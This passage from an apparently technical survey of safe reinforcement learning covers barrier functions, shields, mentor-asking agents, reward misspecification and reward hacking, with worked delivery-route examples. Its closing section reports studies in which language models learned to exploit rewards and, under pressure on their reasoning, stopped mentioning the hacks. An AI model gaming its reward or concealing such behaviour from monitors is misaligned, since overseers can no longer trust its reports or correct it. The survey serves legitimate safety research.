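Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. Here L is the energy the pendulum still needs to reach the top. They compared four sets of controllers over 25 runs each. With the first three sets, the agent could switch off the motor once the pendulum had enough energy and let it coast to the top. The table shows results from tests without random moves. Each test ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the top.

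| Controllers | First ten tests that succeeded | Mean time, first ten | Mean time, last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25.4 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| The same two and two constant forces | 96% | 70.7 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| Two constant forces | 82.4% | 222 seconds | 19.5 seconds |
| Two constant forces and a balancing controller, no coasting | 50.4% | 584 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

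The first agent never failed, and its slowest test took 35.2 seconds. But it ended up about 12 percent slower than the last agent. The fastest strategies sometimes push against the pendulum's motion to turn it around sooner, which the first agent was not allowed to do.

The designer has to know enough physics to find L and prove that every controller lowers it. Random disturbances weaken the result. If each step has only some minimum chance of lowering L by Δ, and L has an upper limit, the agent still reaches the target with probability 1, but no longer by a fixed deadline. With the disturbances in another experiment, no controller could keep the pendulum upright forever.

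### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function asks for less than a Lyapunov function, because it only keeps the system out of danger and doesn't move it towards a target. The designer finds a function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then allows only actions for which the next state s′ satisfies

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s),

where η is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. When the agent picks an action that breaks the rule, the filter usually substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues that combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning.

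For a van approaching an obstacle, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. At 20 metres per second, a van that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, h is 20. With η = 0.1, h may fall no lower than 18 at the next step. On ice, the van might slow down by only 1 metre per second every second and so need 200 metres to stop. The filter, using the dry-road model, would still calculate a margin of 20, but the true margin would be −140, so the van would hit the obstacle even if it braked at once.

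Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors can be. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) describes a method that plans with a simple model but tightens the limits. If disturbances can push a robot at most half a metre off course, the planner keeps the intended path at least half a metre inside the safe area. This guarantees that the robot stays in the safe area only if no disturbance is larger than the assumed bound.

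### Learning where it is safe

Sometimes the designer doesn't know which states are safe, but does know that similar states are about equally safe. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees and measures 10 degrees at its current position. If the slope changes by at most 1 degree per metre, everywhere within 15 metres is safe. The rover can drive to the edge of that area, measure the slope there and extend the safe area.

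In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) developed a statistical version of this idea. A Gaussian process is a probability model in which nearby points tend to have similar values, and its predictions become less certain further from the measurements. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets an agent enter a new state only if the model predicts with high confidence that the state is safe and that the agent can leave it safely. They prove that the algorithm explores the whole safely reachable area without breaking the safety constraint, and they demonstrate it with a rover on digital terrain maps.

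SafeMDP can use measurements taken safely to learn that a cliff is getting close, so it doesn't have to learn by falling. It needs a safe place to start, a measurable quantity that gives warning of danger, and a correct assumption about how smoothly that quantity changes. A narrow crevasse in flat ground would violate the smoothness assumption. The delivery company couldn't use the method on route A if it could measure only whether a van had crashed.

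### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a formal model before learning begins. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds". They treat the problem as a game that the environment wins if the agent breaks a rule. The program finds every state from which the agent can keep following the rules forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield blocks any action that could leave it too little room to stop.

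The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. On Sutton and Barto's grid, it would block the ten steps down from the edge and the step right from the start. Q-learning could then take the shortest path and never fall, even on its first attempt and with ε = 0.1.

The model can be rough and leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, including the rewards. But it must allow for everything the real environment can do that affects safety. If the model omits a crumbling square at the edge, the shield will let the agent walk onto it.

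In many real problems, every action carries some risk, so no shield can rule out harm completely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes shields for such cases and connects them to standard Python software. Like the offline shielding method in the previous section, these shields block any action whose risk of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds it, they allow only the least risky ones.

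Their code example uses a threshold of 0.05, which would allow route A on every trip. Small permitted risks can again add up over a run. The tool can also treat other agents in the environment as opponents, which gives a worst-case guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer say that users' main remaining obstacle is writing the model.

### Asking a mentor

Even when nobody can write a model, someone may know what to do in each situation. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the chance of handing over control approaches zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

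Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own. They acknowledge that Mentee isn't safe overall, because it could misjudge an unfamiliar situation while acting on its own and destroy itself.

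Asking a mentor for help does not always prevent harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To do better, the agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) assume that an action the mentor recommends in one state is almost as safe in similar states, with a difference in risk at most proportional to the distance between the states. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the mentor has recommended it in a state close enough to the current one. If not, the agent asks the mentor what to do and follows the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions of what the mentor would do.

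They prove that the total reward lost compared with the mentor, and the number of questions, both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both therefore shrink to zero per decision, even when mistakes are irreversible and the agent never gets a fresh start. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such result for problems with infinitely many states.

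The rate falls extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that makes a million decisions asks the mentor about 3 percent of the time if n = 1, and about 53 percent of the time if n = 10. With ten dimensions, it would need about 10⁴⁴ decisions to bring the rate below 1 percent. The total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor also approaches zero, but by the same estimate it is still as high as 0.53 after a million decisions if n = 10.

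The theorem also requires the agent to measure the similarity between states perfectly, which means it must always recognise an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues note that this is still a major open problem and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver may drive recklessly too.

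### Is safety possible from the first step?

An agent with no prior knowledge cannot be guaranteed to avoid harm while learning. Suppose one of two actions is fatal and the agent has no information about which. If it picks the first with probability q, its chance of dying is q if the first action is fatal and 1 − q if the second is. In at least one of these cases, the chance is 50 percent or more, and a better learning algorithm can't help because the agent has not learned anything yet. Brunke and colleagues argue more generally that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

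Some recent theorems allow harm at first and rule it out later. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose subtitle includes "zero constraint violation", allows policies to break the limits by a bounded amount during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation doesn't grow with the length of training. This guarantee is useful if early violations overheat a motor, but not if they cause deaths. The bound on the length of the estimation phase grows with the fourth power of the episode length and the square of the number of states.

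Keeping an agent safe from the start can require quite limited knowledge. Designers can build a shield without knowing the rewards, and SafeMDP doesn't need a complete map of the dangers. But designers are most likely to lack knowledge about rare and unfamiliar harms, where a mistake could be most serious.

Knowing that one option is safe doesn't always make it possible to learn about the others safely. If the company knows that trips on route B never end in a crash, it can avoid all harm by using only route B from the first day, but then it learns nothing about route A. By the earlier estimate, showing that route A is better would take about 3,200 trips and 160 crashes. None of the methods above can get that evidence from the company's own trips without the crashes. The company would need another source of evidence, such as near misses that reliably predict crashes or the accident records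 of other firms that use route A.

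## When the reward is wrong

The guarantees covered so far take the reward and cost signals as correct. Suppose a crash on route A really costs the delivery company 200, because its accounts leave out injuries, but the recorded reward is still −40. The true average of route A is then

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−200) = −0.5,

while its recorded average is 7.5 and route B still returns 7.

A company that always takes route B could still get a valid certificate for switching to route A. By the earlier estimate, about 3,200 old records of that route would be enough. The certificate would be correct about the recorded reward, but the true average reward would fall by 7.5 a trip. More data would only make the company more confident in the switch.

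A limit on crashes does better because it doesn't depend on what a crash costs. With a limit of 2 percent, the planner takes route A on 40 percent of trips. But the true average of this policy is 4, so the company would still do better to avoid route A. The limit also fails if the cost signal is wrong. If drivers report only half of all crashes, the planner takes route A on 80 percent of trips, and vans crash on 4 percent of trips. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the general point that constraints can prevent the harm a flawed reward would cause, but that the designer then has to get the constraints right.

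### Reward design in the textbooks

In Section 17.4, Sutton and Barto describe the usual practice of reward design as informal trial and error, in which a designer tries a reward, watches what the agent learns and adjusts the reward if the behaviour is wrong. This corrects only the mistakes the designer sees, and a designer who watches a few trips on route A may not see a crash.

They also warn against rewarding subgoals, because the agent may collect the extra rewards and never reach the real goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. One kind of extra reward is provably harmless:

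F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any bounded function of the state that equals zero wherever a run ends. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a run, all the Φ terms cancel except the first, leaving −Φ(s₀). No action can change that value, so the designer's hints don't change the best policy. This guarantee doesn't help if the original reward was wrong.

Sutton and Barto argue that an agent's goal should sometimes differ from its designer's, because an agent with little time, information or computing power may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. For example, animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes. A reward should therefore be judged by the behaviour it produces, but Sutton and Barto note in Section 17.6 that designers can't know how well that behaviour will match their wishes until learning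 is complete. They compare the problem to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood.

Murphy has one paragraph on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the stated reward in a way the designer did not want. The example is Nick Bostrom's imagined agent that turns the world into a paperclip factory because its reward counts only paperclips. Murphy points to the assistance game as a potential solution. In this game, a person and an agent both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent can gain by asking.

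Suppose the agent thinks the penalty for a crash is equally likely to be 40 or 200. Route A then has an expected value of 3.5, so the agent takes route B, which has an expected value of 7. If the agent can first ask which penalty is correct, it takes the better route in either case, and its expected value rises to 7.25. The benefit of asking depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If it can't ask and thinks the probability of the higher penalty is below about 6 percent, it takes route A.

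### A set of possible rewards

A planner can also judge each policy by the worst reward in a set, as a robust MDP does with transition probabilities. If the penalty for a crash could be anywhere from 40 to 200, the worst case for route A is −0.5 and the company takes route B.

The shape of the set matters a great deal. A simple choice is to assume that every recorded reward is within some constant c of the true one. In the worst case, every true reward is c lower than the recorded one, which lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With c = 160, route A scores −152.5 and route B scores −153, so the robust planner still picks route A.

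Comparing the routes under the same reward function avoids this problem. The recorded reward could be too high by c on route A and too low by c on route B, so route A is certain to be better only if c is below 0.25. But this test would reject almost any change. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that in many realistic cases the recorded reward is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. A useful set has to allow large errors for crashes but only small ones for ordinary deliveries, so someone must already suspect that the crash figure is wrong.

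### Inferring what the designer meant

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, get this information from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward. They treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption: designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. A common formula is

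Pr(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V),

where V is the true return of the policy that the proxy produces in that environment, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer considered only town streets, where crashes never happened. A written crash penalty of 40 or 200 would have produced the same behaviour there, so the choice of 40 is no evidence about the true penalty. If 40 and 200 were equally likely to be the true penalty at first, they still are, and a cautious planner takes route B.

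The result is very different if the designer wrote the reward for the choice between routes A and B. Let β = 1. If the true penalty for a crash is 200, writing 40 leads to a true return of −0.5 and writing 200 leads to 7, so the probability that the designer writes 40 is only 0.0006. If the true penalty is 40, that probability is 0.62. After reading 40, the agent therefore gives the higher penalty a probability of about one in 1,100 and takes route A. This inference is reasonable if the designer checked the results, but badly wrong if the designer didn't know about the injuries.

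The agent needs a risk-averse rule to act on these probabilities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several, including maximising the worst-case reward over a sample of likely reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximate inference and report experiments in which the approach helped avoid side effects of a wrong reward. These results are encouraging, but they don't provide a limit on the harm when the assumption about the designer is false.

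### Proxies that cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however hard the agent tries. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. In symbols, a proxy R̃ and a true reward R are hackable if the agent can choose between two policies π and π′ with

J(π, R̃) > J(π′, R̃) and J(π, R) < J(π′, R).

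Here J(π, R) is the average return of policy π under reward function R. The delivery company's proxy is hackable because always taking route A has a higher average return than always taking route B under the recorded reward, but a lower one under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy passes this test if the agent can use any randomised policy. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and cases where one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy earns them, so each reward function defines one direction in the space of visit counts in which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions' directions differ even slightly, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other.

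The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Suppose the true penalty for a crash is 45, and a third route always returns 7.4. Route A ranks first under the recorded reward, at 7.5, but its true average is 7.25. This proxy is hackable, although choosing route A over the third route loses only 0.15 a trip.

The test is easier to pass with fewer policies. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for finite sets of policies, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the optimised policy and a reference policy. The rewards then pass if the policy that scores higher on the proxy is no worse under the true reward, which is what a company needs to know before it replaces its current policy.

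### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy π_b. They argue that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour, so their definition requires a positive correlation r between the two over the states and actions that π_b visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than π_b.

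They prove that any policy π satisfies

[J(π, R) − J(π_b, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π_b, R̃)] / σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ).

The returns are averages per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π_b. The chi-squared divergence χ², introduced earlier as a distance between models, here measures how far the occupancy measure of π, scaled to add up to 1, is from that of π_b.

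The bound follows from three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π_b. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward.
2. When the policy changes, the gain in the proxy is r times the true gain plus √(1 − r²) times the gain in the remainder.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can gain at most √χ². Solving for the true gain gives the bound.

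Suppose the company now takes route A on 10 percent of trips, and that a delivery and a crash on route A count as separate outcomes. The average recorded reward is 7.05 and the average true reward is 6.25. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98, because both are very low for crashes. But always taking route A raises the recorded average to 7.5 and lowers the true average to −0.5, a loss of 6.75. For this change, χ² is 9 and the bound on the loss is 6.9. A proxy can therefore be highly correlated with the true reward under the old policy and still be unsafe to optimise.

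Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

In the example λ is 0.68, and the best choice is to keep the current policy. This avoids the loss but misses the chance to raise the true average to 7 by always taking route B. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can rule out reward hacking but can't guarantee any gain.

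The method closely resembles safe policy improvement, which also aims to do no worse than the baseline and discourages changes that the evidence doesn't support. But more records don't help here because the error is in the reward, so λ would still be 0.68 after a million trips.

Someone also has to estimate r by measuring the true reward on at least some trips. In 200 trips under the current policy, there is a 37 percent chance of no crash. Without a crash, the recorded and true rewards would agree on every trip, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the penalty would disappear. The theorem also covers only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, so it wouldn't apply to route A if the company had always taken route B.

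A quantiliser, one of the alternatives Laidlaw and colleagues list, needs no estimate of r. It chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction p of what the reference policy would do. Any action is then at most 1/p times as likely as under the reference policy, so for a single decision any expected harm can rise by at most that factor, however wrong the proxy is. With p = 0.2, the company would take route A on half of its trips, and crashes would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of trips, which is the full fivefold increase that the limit allows.

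### Which distance to penalise

Developers of language models use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. They usually penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the new and old policies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a lower bound like theirs in general, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

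The chi-squared divergence is also more sensitive to rare events than the KL divergence. If an outcome's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the change adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

They tested these ideas on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. An agent that optimised speed alone made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method, and higher values are better.

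| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

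On every task, optimising the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the reference policy, while adding the occupancy penalty produced a better one. This is good evidence for the method, although the gain in pandemic control was only about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved. The results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure that reward couldn't identify that strength. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward was a larger learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

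### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Penalties can also hide reward hacking without preventing it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open-source language models consistently learned to exploit their rewards. Models trained with a KL penalty still did so, but their written reasoning misleadingly described a real attempt to solve the problem.

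Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

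In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure is therefore a likely cause of the change, although the evidence comes from only two runs. Anyone who judged the first run by the model's words would have thought its behaviour had improved a lot, when it had actually got worse.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A drop in cheating is more convincing if testers check the models' actions and solutions as well as their written reasoning.
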